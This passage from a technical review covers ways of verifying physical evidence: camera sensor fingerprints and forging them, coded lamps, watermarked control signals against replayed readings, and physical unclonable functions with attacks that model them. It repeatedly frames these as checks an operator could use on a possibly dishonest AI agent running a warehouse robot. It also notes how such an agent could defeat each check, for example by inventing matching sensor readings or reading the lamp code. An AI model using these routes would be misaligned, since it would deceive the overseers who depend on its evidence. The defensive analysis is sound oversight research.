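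For most iPhones, the false acceptance rate was 0.2% or less. It was as high as 18.1% for the Samsung Galaxy S10 and 28.6% for the Huawei P20 Pro. The Fujifilm X-T30, a dedicated camera, had a rate of 99.2%, so the test accepted nearly every picture from the wrong camera. Serial numbers in the files confirmed that these were different cameras. A higher threshold would not solve the problem, because pictures from the wrong device often scored well above the median for the right one.

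The researchers found a likely cause only for the iPhone 11 Pro, which had a false-match rate of 8.5%. Most of its false matches involved pictures taken in portrait mode, which blurs the background. *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern* (2025) describes the artificial noise that this mode adds and its effect on the test. For the other brands, neither the content of the pictures nor the data in the files explained the errors.

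These rates are not comparable with the 2009 rate, because cameras of different models are much less likely to share a processing pattern. These rates matter most where many devices are identical. If a warehouse buys 50 robots with the same camera, a match might show only that one of the 50 took the picture.

In *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026) asked whether the individual fingerprint is gone or just hidden by the shared pattern. They tested 30 recent phones from Google, Samsung and Apple, comparing only phones with the same model and software version. To keep false acceptances at 5%, they had to raise the threshold from 60 to between 213 and 2,652, depending on the group. At those thresholds, the test recognised the right phone in only 11.2% to 52.5% of cases.

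Their remedy is to score the picture against the other phones in the group as well, and subtract the average of those scores:

ΔPCE = PCE(suspect phone) − average PCE(other phones in the group)

The shared pattern raises all the scores, so the subtraction removes much of its effect. The new score recognised the right phone in 44.0% to 93.8% of cases, again with 5% false acceptances. The biggest improvement, from 11.2% to 93.8%, was for the iPhone 17 Pro Max with iOS 26.1.

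This is good evidence that the individual fingerprint is still there, but the figures overstate how well the method works. In every comparison with a wrong phone, the right phone was among the others, and its high score lowered the wrong phone's result. Two of the eight groups had only two phones, so the test there only picked the better fit of the two. A verifier who suspects forgery can't assume that any of the phones took the picture. Loison and colleagues say that the method is not ready for real cases, and that a 5% false acceptance rate is too high for forensic use anyway.

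In video, electronic stabilisation shifts the frames to cancel camera shake, so a given sensor pixel no longer lands in the same place in every frame. Iuliani and colleagues note that the test fails unless the analyst corrects for this. Heavy compression also removes much of the pattern from each frame, and Fridrich says a good fingerprint may take thousands of frames. Most of the resulting errors are false rejections, so a video that fails the test may well be genuine.

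### Imitated fingerprints

A forger can't manufacture a second sensor with the same flaws, but can estimate the fingerprint from any pictures the camera's owner publishes, just as analysts do. Chips that serve as physical unclonable functions avoid this problem by producing a different response to each input. Researchers have known since the method's early days that someone could use a copied fingerprint to frame an innocent person.

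Geradts (2026) measured how well such imitations work on simulated cameras in *Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack*. In 100 trials, forgery raised pictures' scores against the victim's camera from about 0 to 60, enough to reach the usual threshold. The typical change to a pixel was about 0.1% of the full brightness range, too small to notice.

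*Sensor Noise Camera Identification*, by Goljan, Fridrich and Chen, presents ways to expose these forgeries. The best-known defence, the triangle test, works because averaging photographs to imitate a fingerprint never removes all their random noise. The forged picture carries traces of that noise, so it resembles those photographs too closely.

For example, suppose one of the victim's photographs has a correlation of 0.15 with the camera's fingerprint, and the suspect picture has a correlation of 0.10. If the two pictures share only the fingerprint, the correlation between their residuals should be about 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015. (The full formula also corrects for the content of the pictures and for errors in the estimated fingerprint.) A measured correlation of 0.025 would suggest that the forger had used that photograph.

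The victim needs a collection of photographs that includes the ones the forger used and some the forger can't have had. Fridrich also used 358 photographs to measure how much the correlations normally vary. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the test identified 95% to 100% of the source photographs when the forger had used 20. This fell to 21% to 63% with 100 photographs and 3% to 15% with 200, because each photograph then leaves a fainter trace.

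Even detection rates as low as these can be useful. If the victim checked exactly the 200 photographs that the forger had used, a 3% detection rate would flag about six of them, compared with 0.2 expected by chance. Fridrich says a version of the test that pools all the candidates still works when the forger has used more than 300, though it becomes less reliable as the collection includes more unrelated photographs.

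Geradts's version compares the suspect picture's score with those of known unrelated pictures. In simulated trials, it caught every forgery with a 5% false alarm rate, and 99% of them with a 1% rate. A standard statistical cut-off of 3 would have wrongly flagged 13% of innocent pictures. The 1% figure is unreliable because it depends on a single picture out of 100. The simulated fingerprints were also several times stronger than the one in Fridrich's example, and the forger had only ten photographs. Geradts warns that analysts would have to set new thresholds on real cameras.

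Other defences look for signs that the picture came from a different model of camera, such as the wrong compression settings or traces of the wrong colour processing. They need a record of how the victim's camera normally behaves, and they fail if the forger's camera is the same model. *On the Reliability of the PNU for Source Camera Identification Tasks* (2020) reports a different kind of imitation that requires physical access to the camera and a second camera of the same model. The paper's experiments still supported the fingerprint's robustness.

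Fridrich points out that the triangle test may fail if the forger has had the victim's camera, taken new pictures with it and deleted them. Someone framing a stranger would rarely have that access, but an AI agent that controls a robot has it all the time. To rely on the test when overseeing such an agent, the operator would need a complete record of the camera's output, kept where the agent could not alter it.

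### Do generated pictures have a camera fingerprint?

An AI-generated image has never been through a sensor, so by default it has no camera fingerprint, but it may have one from its generator. The review *Methods and Trends in Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2025) describes how Marra and colleagues found a stable pattern in 2019 by averaging the residuals of many generated images, much as an analyst does for a camera.

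Generators may also get the general character of sensor noise wrong. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that they fail to reproduce natural camera noise in simple parts of a picture, where there is little detail to hide it. Better training could fix this, but a generator can't learn one camera's fingerprint from other cameras' pictures.

*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) supports this distinction. It added artificial noise based on a physically realistic sensor model, which reproduced the statistics of camera noise but not the fingerprint of the camera in question.

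The same work tested photographs in which an AI tool had repainted one area. Ordinary repainting destroyed the fingerprint everywhere, because the tool re-encodes the whole picture, including the parts it was not supposed to change. When the original pixels were kept outside the repainted area, the fingerprint there was intact and the classical forensic methods failed. Testing the picture block by block should in principle still detect that the fingerprint is missing from the repainted area, but Fridrich's version ignores areas smaller than 64 by 64 pixels, and an altered label on a crate can fit in an area that small.

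A forger can also add a real camera's fingerprint to a generated picture. Geradts cites work from 2025 that did this, and other work in which a neural network imitated the traces of a camera model without explicitly estimating a fingerprint. Learned imitation weakens the statistical link that the triangle test relies on, and Geradts considers it an open problem to find a defence that analysts could explain in court. Cameras that sign their pictures don't have this weakness, because a digital signature doesn't reveal the key that produced it.

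## Secret signals added to light and to machines

A camera's fingerprint stays the same for years, so a forger has plenty of time to copy it from published pictures. Other checks use a secret that keeps changing. The verifier makes small random changes to something in the scene, such as the brightness of a lamp or the power of a heater, and keeps a private record of them. A genuine recording must contain the physical response to those changes at the right moments. The changes look like ordinary noise to anyone without the record.

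A secret signal gives the analyst an advantage over a forger that passive checks, such as comparing shadows, do not. Michael and colleagues call this advantage information asymmetry, meaning that the analyst knows something that no public training data contains. Their signal also carries extra information about the scene, so a fake has to satisfy more constraints even if the secret leaks.

### How a coded lamp works

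The method, noise-coded illumination, makes a lamp flicker very slightly according to a random code. Take one pixel in a video from a fixed camera, in a room with a single lamp where nothing moves. The pixel's brightness in frame t is

y(t) = (l + c(t))·r + n(t)

where l is the lamp's average brightness, c(t) is the code, r is the share of the lamp's light that the pixel receives from the scene, and n(t) is noise. The code is positive as often as negative, so the lamp is no brighter on average than it would be without it.

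To recover r, the analyst multiplies the pixel's brightness in each frame by the code for that frame, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the squared code:

r ≈ Σ c(t)·y(t) / Σ c(t)²

The constant light l·r cancels out because the code averages to zero. Most of the noise also cancels because it is uncorrelated with the code.

Suppose the lamp's brightness is 100 and the code for four frames is +1, −1, +1, −1. Without noise, a piece of white paper with r = 0.8 has brightness 80.8, 79.2, 80.8 and 79.2. Multiplying each value by its code and adding the results gives 80.8 − 79.2 + 80.8 − 79.2 = 3.2, and dividing by 4 gives 0.8, which equals r. If a forger pastes in a white patch that stays at 80 in every frame, the same calculation gives 0.

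Repeating this for every pixel produces what Michael and colleagues call a code image, which shows the scene as if that lamp were the only light. If several lamps have unrelated codes, the analyst can extract a separate image for each. From one video of a conference room, the researchers recovered a view lit only by an LED lamp and another lit only by a large monitor, although a ceiling light was also on.

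The code varies between 2 and 9 times per second. A camera that records 24 frames per second can't capture variations faster than 12 per second, and very slow variations might make the camera adjust its exposure. The flicker is weakest at the frequencies where people notice it most.

### How much footage the analyst needs

The code can be weaker than the noise in each frame if the video is long enough. Suppose, with invented values, that the code typically changes the lamp's brightness by 1%, that the noise is typically 2% of the pixel's brightness, and that the video has 900 frames, or 30 seconds at 30 frames per second. Then

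typical error = noise / (code × √frames) = 2% / (1% × √900) ≈ 0.07

The recovered value of r is therefore off by about 7%. A genuine white pixel would come out at 100% of its true value and a pasted one at 0%, each give or take 7%. Averaging blocks of four pixels halves the error but makes the code image less sharp.

Other light in the scene makes the task harder. If an ordinary lamp supplies half the light, the code changes the pixel by only 0.5% and the error doubles to 13%. If sunlight supplies 95% of the light, the error is 133%, which makes a single pixel useless to the analyst.

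### How inserted objects and cuts show up

Most edits erase the code in the part of the picture they change, so an inserted object looks black in the code image. In the conference-room video, the researchers edited a stuffed animal onto the table. It reflected no light from either coded source and cast no shadow in the code images. A real person's head cast a shadow in them, even though the ceiling light had made this shadow almost invisible in the original video.

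A black coat or a dark corner also looks black in a code image, so the analyst has to compare the code image with the original frame. An object that looks well lit in the frame but black in the code image is suspicious.

To find cuts, the analyst splits the video into short segments and looks for the part of the code that matches each one. For an unedited video, plotting the time in the code against the time in the video gives an unbroken diagonal line. A cut makes the line jump, and the size of the jump shows how much time is missing. A change of speed alters the slope. An old recording matches an old part of the code, so this method can also expose genuine footage that someone presents as new.

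Cuts are easier to detect than inserted objects because the analyst can average the whole frame. Averaging a million pixels divides their random noise by 1,000. Michael and colleagues could still align a video with the code when the flicker changed the average pixel by less than one brightness level out of 255.

### Tests of coded lamps

The researchers filmed nine real settings, including a lecture hall, a television interview and a public event with an audience of more than 100 people. No one in that audience noticed the flicker. The researchers used ordinary computer and television screens and an LED light that cost less than $50. They had to modify the LED light's dimming circuit.

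The edited lecture-hall video had a changed slide, a surveillance camera added to the back wall and part of the speech removed. The code images exposed both visual changes, and the missing speech appeared as a break in the diagonal. In another test, the method correctly identified a video slowed to 0.6 times its original speed, even after YouTube and Reddit had compressed it. Extreme compression degrades the code images sooner than it degrades the timing check.

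Every genuine recording contains the code, so a forger who knows about the method can try to estimate it from the footage. Michael and colleagues tested several such attacks, which tended to leave detectable traces. Even small errors in the estimated code either left remnants of the original video or made the new content inconsistent with the rest of the scene. These results are encouraging, but the people who designed the defence also chose the attacks, and they say they can't anticipate every strategy.

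They found it especially difficult to detect edits that change how much light a surface reflects without changing its shape, such as changing the colour of a jacket. This is a serious gap for the warehouse operator, because the print on a crate's label is also a pattern of lighter and darker surfaces.

If the code leaked, a forger would still have to work out how each lamp lights the new content. Michael and colleagues correctly argue that this is strictly harder than faking an ordinary video, but it is probably less of an obstacle now than when they wrote in 2025. In the lamp experiments by Küchler and colleagues, the best image editing models estimated the effect of a single lamp fairly well, at least in still pictures.

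The method also has trouble with constant movement, overexposed areas and places that the coded light doesn't reach. In the outdoor test, sunlight made the ordinary alignment fail, but the researchers recovered the code by concentrating on shaded areas and surfaces facing away from the sun.

### Linking the light to the speaker

Another weakness of a code that doesn't depend on what happens in the room is that a forger could copy a valid signal from a real video onto a fake, as Schwartz, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Combating Falsification of Speech Videos with Live Optical Signatures (Extended Version)*. They add that a knowledgeable analyst has to interpret the code images by hand.

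Their alternative, VeriLight, hides a description of the speaker in the light. A small device near the speaker films the event and compresses the speaker's identity and facial movements into 150 bits. It then uses a secret key to compute a message authentication code, a short string that nobody without the key can produce for a new message. The device projects the description and the code onto a nearby surface, such as part of a podium or curtain, as changes in light too faint for people to notice. To check a video, software reads the hidden data, confirms that it came from the device, and compares the description with the face in the video. If someone copies the signal into a fake video, the check fails because the description doesn't match the face.

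In tests, VeriLight detected all the fakes, scoring at least 0.99 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. When a forger had changed only 1.35 seconds of a video, it still scored at least 0.90. VeriLight also withstood simulated attackers who could see all of the software but not the key.

VeriLight's protection is narrower than a coded lamp's. It checks only the face, so it would miss a changed slide or an object added to the background. Cameras must stay still and within 60 degrees of straight ahead, and the tested range without optical zoom is only 3 metres. Schwartz and colleagues also assume that nobody tampers with the device at the event.

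The idea of linking light to speech is older. *Improvements to time bracketed authentication* proposed letting the sound in a room control some of its lights, so that the picture would contain evidence of the soundtrack. Anyone who changed the words would then have to change the lighting too.

Ordinary cameras can record only slow variations in light, which people can also see as flicker. *Towards Imperceptible Watermarking Via Environment Illumination for Consumer Cameras* (2025) addresses this by varying the mix of wavelengths in white LED light instead of its brightness. Cameras and human eyes respond differently to these wavelengths, so several consumer cameras detected the signal while it stayed below the threshold of human vision in a user study.

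### Glass spheres and coloured screens

The secret can also be an object. Ma, Chai and colleagues (2022), in *Totems*, put four glass spheres in front of a scene before photographing it. Each sphere shows a small, distorted view of the scene from a different position. The verifier, who knows the size of the spheres and how strongly the glass bends light, traces the rays back through them and builds a 3D model of the scene. Software then uses the model to predict what the camera should have recorded and compares the prediction with the photograph.

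The researchers scored the method on how accurately it located edits, with 1 being perfect. It scored 0.74 for people pasted into a photograph and 0.67 for people removed with Photoshop. The better of two software detectors that didn't use the spheres scored 0.15 and 0.18, respectively.

The secret in this experiment was weak because the spheres were ordinary products with specifications from the manufacturer. A forger who knew the specifications could use graphics software to calculate how light passes through the glass, which would make forgery much easier. Ma and colleagues suggest more complicated shapes, which would be harder to infer from a picture. Simhon's later thesis, *A New Framework for Refraction-Based Image Verification*, proposes learning how an object bends light instead of calculating it.

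Spheres also have to be in the picture, where they take up a lot of space. Ma and colleagues treat a photograph without them as impossible to verify. The moiré badge has the same limitation, since Qing and colleagues make no claim about videos that don't show it.

In a video call, the verifier can use the other person's screen as a lamp. Gerstner and Farid (2022), in *Detecting Real-Time Deep-Fake Videos Using Active Illumination*, change the colour of part of the screen and measure whether the colour of the person's face changes with it. *Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing with Active Probing* (2022) displays a pattern and looks for its reflection in the person's eyes. A forger can see the colour or pattern as soon as it appears, so these signals don't stay secret. The forger has to calculate the right response during the call, and this barrier gets lower as generators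 get faster. (Physical unclonable functions also respond to unpredictable questions, but the answer depends on one particular object.)

### Replayed readings in industrial plants

Engineers used secret variations to catch false sensor readings for years before anyone applied them to deepfakes. An attacker who controls a factory's sensors can record them while everything is normal, then replay the recording while damaging the equipment. According to Weerakkody, Mo and Sinopoli's *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems using robust physical watermarking* (2014), interest in such attacks grew after Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged industrial equipment.

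The usual defence compares each reading with a prediction. Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, start from a simple model of the plant, meaning the machine or process under control:

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + w(t)

y(t) = C·x(t) + v(t)

Here x is the true state of the plant, such as a tank's temperature relative to its target. The control input, such as the heater's power, is u, and the sensor reading is y. A determines how much of the present state carries over to the next moment, B how strongly the control acts, and C how the state appears in the reading. Random disturbances affect the plant (w) and the sensor (v).

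A standard algorithm called a Kalman filter uses past readings and control inputs to predict the next reading, ŷ(t). The difference z(t) = y(t) − ŷ(t) is the residual. If σ² is its normal variance, the detector adds up the last T squared residuals,

g(t) = Σ z² / σ²

and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. With one sensor and no attack, g averages T.

A replay can pass this test because the recorded readings are real and have the right statistics. The filter's predictions may disagree with them at first, but the filter uses the replayed readings to correct its predictions. If the disagreement shrinks at each step, the detector eventually raises alarms no more often than it would without an attack. In other plants the disagreement grows, and the detector catches the replay.

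### Adding a secret variation to the controls

Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a remedy in *Secure control against replay attacks* (2009). The controller calculates the best input u*(t) as usual, then adds a random number that the attacker doesn't know:

u(t) = u*(t) + Δu(t)

This added signal is now called a physical watermark. The real plant responds to it and the prediction accounts for it, so the residuals are normal if the readings are genuine. Replayed readings contain the response to an old watermark instead of the current one, which makes the residuals larger.

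The watermark also pushes the plant slightly off course all the time, whether or not anyone attacks it. Engineers measure this with a control cost J, the average of the squared errors in the plant's state plus the squared control effort, each multiplied by a chosen weight. If the watermark has variance Q, and the plant has one input and one sensor, the cost and benefit are

extra control cost = (V + B²S)·Q

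average z²/σ² during a replay = 1 + 2C²U/σ², with U = B²Q / (1 − a²)

V is the weight on control effort, S measures how much a disturbance in the plant will add to later control cost, and a is the fraction of a disagreement between prediction and readings that remains after one step. The 2 appears because the old watermark affects the replayed readings and the new one affects the prediction. With more inputs and sensors, the letters are matrices, but both the cost and the benefit still grow in proportion to the watermark's variance.

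In an invented example, A = B = C = 1, the disturbance has variance 0.5 in the plant and 1 in the sensor, and the control cost weights squared state errors by 0.5 and squared control effort by 1. The standard formulas then give S = 1, σ² = 2, a = 0.25 and a control cost of 0.75. A watermark with Q = 0.1 adds 0.2 to the cost, an increase of 27%. During a replay, it raises the average squared residual from 1 to about 1.11.

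That is a small signal for a substantial sacrifice. Over 100 readings, g would normally total about 100, give or take 14, so a total of 111 during a replay would not stand out. Over 2,500 readings, the normal total would be about 2,500, give or take 71, and a replay would raise it to about 2,767. The operator would notice that, but perhaps too late to save the equipment.

The detector can do better by using the watermark's actual values, which determine the exact pattern a replay should leave in the residuals. Looking for that pattern is much like correlating a video with the lamp's code. In the example, this test would give the same separation with about 270 readings instead of 2,500. Liu and colleagues describe its optimal form.

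The designer can either cap the performance lost to the watermark and detect as well as possible within that cap, or set a level of detection and minimise the loss. Both approaches give watermarks that differ only in strength. A watermark that varies smoothly gives the designer more freedom to improve this trade-off, but its next value is easier to predict from the previous ones.

### How well watermarks work against other attacks

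The basic method needs an accurate model of the plant, which can be hard to obtain. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that learns the model while the plant is running and adjusts the watermark as it learns. The paper proves that the watermark converges to the optimal one, as long as the plant is linear and its behaviour doesn't change over time. An attack that started before the algorithm had learned enough could still be a problem.

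Replay is also one of the simpler ways to fake readings. The survey by Liu, Mo and Johansson reports that Rubio-Hernán and colleagues found a more capable class of attacker that the original watermark did not detect, and that they proposed using several watermarks instead of one.

Satchidanandan and Kumar, in *Secure Control of Networked Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a broader guarantee. They consider a sensor that can report any false values, while the actuator (the motor, valve or heater that acts on the plant) adds a random signal hidden from the sensor. They show that the sensor can't distort its readings significantly without being detected. This is closer to the problem of a dishonest AI agent, which could invent plausible new readings instead of replaying old ones. The result covers a mathematical model with one input and one output, and the survey describes later extensions to systems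 with several of each.

Other designs try to disturb the plant less. One adds the watermark only periodically. Another adds a watermark to each sensor's output and removes it at the controller, so the plant runs normally. The second helps against an attacker between the sensor and the controller, but not against one who can change the reading before the sensor adds the watermark. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues also describe a "moving target" approach, which changes how the system behaves instead of adding noise to its controls.

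There is much less practical evidence than theory. Liu and colleagues illustrated their 2019 algorithm with a numerical example and an industrial process. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) extends the method to digitally controlled machines that move continuously, and compares detection rates for a quadrotor drone at different sampling intervals. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) studies another design and names the two numbers that matter most for judging any design, the detection rate and the loss of performance. These studies don't show how well a watermark would work on a robot that slips, wears out and bumps into things. If the model leaves out such behaviour, the residuals grow, and the operator has to accept more false alarms or raise the threshold and miss more attacks.

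### Who controls the signal

Coded lamps and watermarked controls work only if the verifier controls something that affects the evidence and keeps the code secret. A company can install coded lamps in its own warehouse, but it can't do much to verify a photograph taken in a sunny street. In a plant, the watermark has to affect the quantity that the sensor measures. Randomly varying the heater's output helps to check the thermometer, but not a door sensor.

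If the warehouse agent calculates the robot's motor commands, including the watermark, it can work out what a genuine sensor would report and invent matching readings. To prevent this, separate hardware would have to add the watermark after the agent has issued its commands. The lamps have the same weakness, since an agent that can read the lighting controller's memory has the code.

The code must also stay secret longer for video than for a control system. A watermark in a heater protects current readings, so learning last week's watermark values doesn't help an attacker fake today's readings. But someone can forge a video years after an event, and a leaked lamp code makes it easier to forge any video filmed under that lamp's coded light. Michael and colleagues leave open how to manage access to the codes. For VeriLight, Schwartz and colleagues propose a secure cloud service that holds the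 keys and checks videos for the public, so everyone has to trust whoever runs it.

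## Objects that cannot be copied: physical unclonable functions

The secret code for a lamp or a heater is a file, and anyone who breaks into the controller can copy it. A physical unclonable function (PUF) instead keeps the secret in the random flaws of an object. The verifier sends the object an input, called a challenge, and checks its response. The main threat is a forger who predicts the responses without copying the object, and for many PUFs a fairly simple program can do this.

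### Laser light in a cloudy block

The first PUF, which Pappu proposed in 2001, was optical. *Strong PUFs*, by Rührmair, Busch and Katzenbeisser, describes the design. A laser shines into a transparent block that contains many randomly placed particles. The light bounces off them and leaves the block as many overlapping waves. A camera behind the block records a pattern called speckle, with bright spots where the waves arrive in step and dark spots where they cancel out. The challenge is the angle and position of the laser beam, and the response is the speckle pattern.

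Tiny changes in the block matter because brightness depends on the square of the wave's height. Two equal waves that arrive in step are four times as bright as one wave alone (2² = 4). If one travels half a wavelength further, they cancel completely. For a red laser, half a wavelength is about 0.0003 millimetres, so a copy of the block would need its particles in almost exactly the same places.

Some systems keep the laser still and change the phase of each part of the beam, meaning how far the wave is through its cycle. Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Noise-limited secret key agreement with twin optical physically unclonable functions*, gives the usual model:

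E_m = T_m1·E₁ + T_m2·E₂ + … + T_mN·E_N

brightness at point m = |E_m|²

Here E₁ to E_N are the light waves entering the N parts of the block, and E_m is the wave that reaches point m on the camera. Each T describes how much light gets from one part to that point and how far its phase shifts. The T's are practically random and differ from block to block. Software then turns the camera's picture into bits, for example by filtering it and recording which areas are above the median.

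The main drawback is that someone has to read the block with precise external equipment, which is difficult to fit into an electronic device.

### Two signals racing through a chip

Gassend and colleagues introduced silicon PUFs in 2002, according to *Quantum Computer Fingerprinting using Error Syndromes* (2025). The best-known design is the arbiter circuit, in which an electrical signal splits in two and the halves race through a series of stages. At each stage, one bit of the challenge determines whether the two signals go straight on or swap paths. The arbiter at the end outputs one bit showing which signal arrived first. The designer makes the two paths equally long, but random manufacturing variations make one slightly faster.

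Fei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks*, write the standard model of this race as

Δ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N

x_i = c_i · c_(i+1) · … · c_N

The response is +1 if Δ is positive and −1 if it is negative. N is the number of stages, and w_i is the difference in delay that stage i contributes. The challenge bit c_i is +1 if the signals go straight through stage i and −1 if they cross. The x's account for the crossings, because each crossing turns a lead on the top path into a lead on the bottom path.

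Suppose a circuit has three stages with delay differences of 3, −1 and 1 picoseconds, and the challenge is straight, crossed, straight (+1, −1, +1). Then x₁ = −1, x₂ = −1 and x₃ = +1, so Δ = −3 + 1 + 1 = −1 and the response is −1. If the last stage is crossed as well, all three x's change sign, so Δ and the response both become +1.

### Enrolment and identification

Suppose the warehouse robot contains a PUF. Before the AI agent gets the robot, the operator privately records a list of challenges and the PUF's responses to them, called challenge-response pairs. This step is called enrolment. To identify the robot later, the operator sends it some challenges from the list and counts how many bits of its answers differ from the stored responses. The robot passes if few enough bits differ. The operator then deletes the pairs used, because anyone who overheard the exchange could give the same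 answers next time.

A pass shows that whoever replied had access to the PUF or a good model of it, but not that the robot moved the crate. Some protocols do use similar objects as evidence of temperature or distance. The operator must also keep the list secret, because a thief who copies it can answer every challenge on it. The PUF therefore removes the stored secret from the robot but not from the operator's computer. PUFs with a public description don't need this list because the check relies on how fast the object answers.

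This procedure requires a strong PUF, which has so many challenges that nobody could record all the responses even in weeks. A weak PUF has only a few challenges, sometimes just one. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi, 2026) describes a common type made from ordinary memory cells. When the chip powers up, slight mismatches between transistors push each cell towards 0 or 1. The device turns this pattern into a key for conventional cryptography, using error correction because a single wrong bit would make the key useless.

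The names are a little misleading, since a weak PUF can be harder to predict than a strong one. Its memory cells are essentially independent, so knowing the values of some reveals almost nothing about the others. But a weak PUF still produces a digital key, and *Strong PUFs* points out that attackers may be able to extract it by measuring the chip's power consumption, as they can with other keys.

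### How many wrong bits to allow

A PUF rarely gives exactly the same response twice. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (Karimian, 2026) lists temperature, supply voltage, ageing and measurement noise as causes. The verifier has to tolerate some errors without accepting a different object.

Arnal Martínez, Martínez-Carrasco Romero and colleagues (2026), in *Photonic processors that carry their own unclonable fingerprint*, measured both kinds of difference on two optical chips of the same design. Each challenge produced a 1,107-bit response. When the researchers repeated a challenge on the same chip, 4.9% of the bits changed on average, and never more than 22.1%. When they gave the same challenge to both chips, the responses differed in 50.0% of the bits on average, and never less than 43.0%. Any threshold between 22.1% and 43.0% would have told the two chips apart without error in this experiment.

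Now take a test with 128 bits that allows up to 32 errors, or 25%. A forger who guesses has an even chance of getting each bit right. If the bits are independent, the chance of passing is

[C(128,0) + C(128,1) + … + C(128,32)] / 2¹²⁸ ≈ 6.4 × 10⁻⁹

where C(128,k) is the number of ways to get exactly k bits wrong. This is about 6 passes in a billion attempts. A program that can predict some of the bits does much better:

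| Share of bits the forger predicts correctly | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | About 6 in a billion |
| 62% | About 1 in 800 |
| 75% | Slightly more than half |
| 95% | Practically certain |

At 95% accuracy, the program makes six or seven errors on average and fails the test less than once in 100 trillion attempts. A stricter threshold won't help if the real object also gets 5% of its bits wrong, because it then makes as many errors on average as the program.

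The calculation for the guesser depends heavily on the bits being independent. In an extreme case, the 128 bits might consist of 32 groups of four identical bits. A forger who knew this would need to guess only 32 bits, with at most 8 errors, and would pass about once in 286 attempts.

Arnal Martínez and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. Their chip's bits come from comparing the brightness of light at neighbouring wavelengths. At the finest setting it would have produced 4,509 bits per challenge, but neighbouring bits had a correlation of 0.21. Averaging the wavelengths in blocks of four reduced the correlation to 0.04 and left the 1,107 bits.

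### How machine learning changed the field

The inventors of the arbiter circuit noticed early on that standard machine learning could predict its responses. Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues (2010) then showed in *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions* how widespread the problem was. They used known challenge-response pairs to build programs that gave the same responses as the original PUF to almost all challenges. Such a program is easier to copy than any physical object. They succeeded against arbiter circuits and ring oscillators, another common design, of any size, and against several more complicated designs up to a certain size.

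One of these was the XOR arbiter PUF, which gives the same challenge to several arbiter circuits and returns 1 if an odd number of them output 1. This hides the individual responses, and for a while adding more circuits seemed to make the PUF exponentially harder to model.

Li, Mursi and colleagues (2022), in *A New Security Boundary of Component Differentially Challenged XOR PUFs*, tested how far this protection went on simulated, noise-free PUFs with 64 stages. They tried two kinds of attack, a logistic regression that they adapted to the circuit's structure and a general neural network. The table gives the number of pairs each attack needed and the accuracy it reached.

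| Circuits combined | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.5 million pairs, 98% | 1.2 million pairs, 99% |
| 7 | 10 million pairs, 98% | 2 million pairs, 99% |
| 8 | 40 million pairs, 96% | 10 million pairs, 99% |
| 9 | Failed with 100 million pairs | 40 million pairs, 99% |

Every successful attack in the table would easily pass the 128-bit test. Training the neural network for nine circuits took only ten minutes on a 128-core computing cluster. Real hardware was no harder to attack. On programmable chips, the network reached 96% accuracy with 2 million pairs for eight circuits and 4 million for nine.

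Attackers can do better still if they can choose the challenges. In 2015, Becker showed that repeating the same challenges revealed enough to model each circuit in an XOR arbiter PUF separately. Designers responded by making the circuits more reliable or by refusing to answer a challenge twice. Sayadi, Nguyen and colleagues defeated both defences in *Breaking XOR Arbiter PUFs with Chosen Challenge Attack* (2025). With 3.4 million pairs from a simulated PUF that combined ten perfectly reliable circuits, their program predicted 93.0% of responses. An earlier method predicted 50.3% with the same number of pairs, no better than guessing.

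Their results for even larger PUFs are less impressive than they look. For 16 circuits, Sayadi and colleagues report an accuracy of about 94% and regard the attack as successful. But this is the accuracy for each circuit separately, and an error in any one of them can flip the final bit. If the errors are independent, the combined prediction is right with probability

(1 + (2 × 0.94 − 1)¹⁶) / 2 ≈ 0.56

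A program that is right 56% of the time would almost never pass the 128-bit test. The models might still be a starting point for a better attack, so their low accuracy is a weak reason to trust a 16-circuit PUF.

Several groups have published the code for their attacks, so a capable AI agent could probably model many arbiter-based PUFs without inventing a new attack, if it could get the challenge-response pairs.

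### Why a huge number of challenges is not enough

A 64-stage arbiter circuit has 2⁶⁴ possible challenges, or about 18 billion billion, which would take far too long to record. But the model has only 64 unknown numbers, the w's. Each known response narrows down their possible values, and a forger with good estimates can calculate all the other responses from the formula.

Some responses completely determine others. In the three-stage example, crossing the last stage reversed the response. The model predicts this for every challenge, because c_N appears in all the x's. Half of the 18 billion billion responses are therefore the other half with the sign changed.

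Fei and colleagues calculated how much a few known responses reveal about others in general. For a three-stage circuit, a forger who knew three particular responses could predict a fourth with a little over 70% accuracy. With 64 stages, even one known response made others measurably easier to predict. The effect was about a fifth as large in a feed-forward circuit, where the result of an early race controls a later stage.

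Optical PUFs have the same weakness in principle. Suppose a modulator divides the laser beam into 1,000 parts and gives each part one of two phases. This allows about 10³⁰¹ challenges, but in Nikolopoulos's model only 1,000 T's determine the brightness at any one point on the camera. An optical PUF has far fewer unknown numbers than challenges, but it has far more unknown numbers than an arbiter circuit, so it should be much harder to model.

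One influential description of strong PUFs requires about 2¹⁰⁰ possible challenges and responses that reveal almost nothing about each other. *Strong PUFs* argues that these two requirements probably contradict each other, because the amount of information any physical object can hold grows much more slowly than the number of possible challenges. Most of the responses must therefore depend on each other somehow, and the PUF is secure only as long as nobody finds out how.

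### What a claim of resistance is worth

Designers usually argue that a new PUF is secure by showing that they tried to model it and failed. Other researchers have often succeeded later. Fei and colleagues cite the Interpose PUF, which designers proposed in 2018 as a defence against machine learning and researchers broke in 2020. A type of feed-forward PUF proposed in 2020 was broken in 2024. A PUF can score well on standard tests of randomness and still be broken, because those tests don't measure how well a program can learn its responses.

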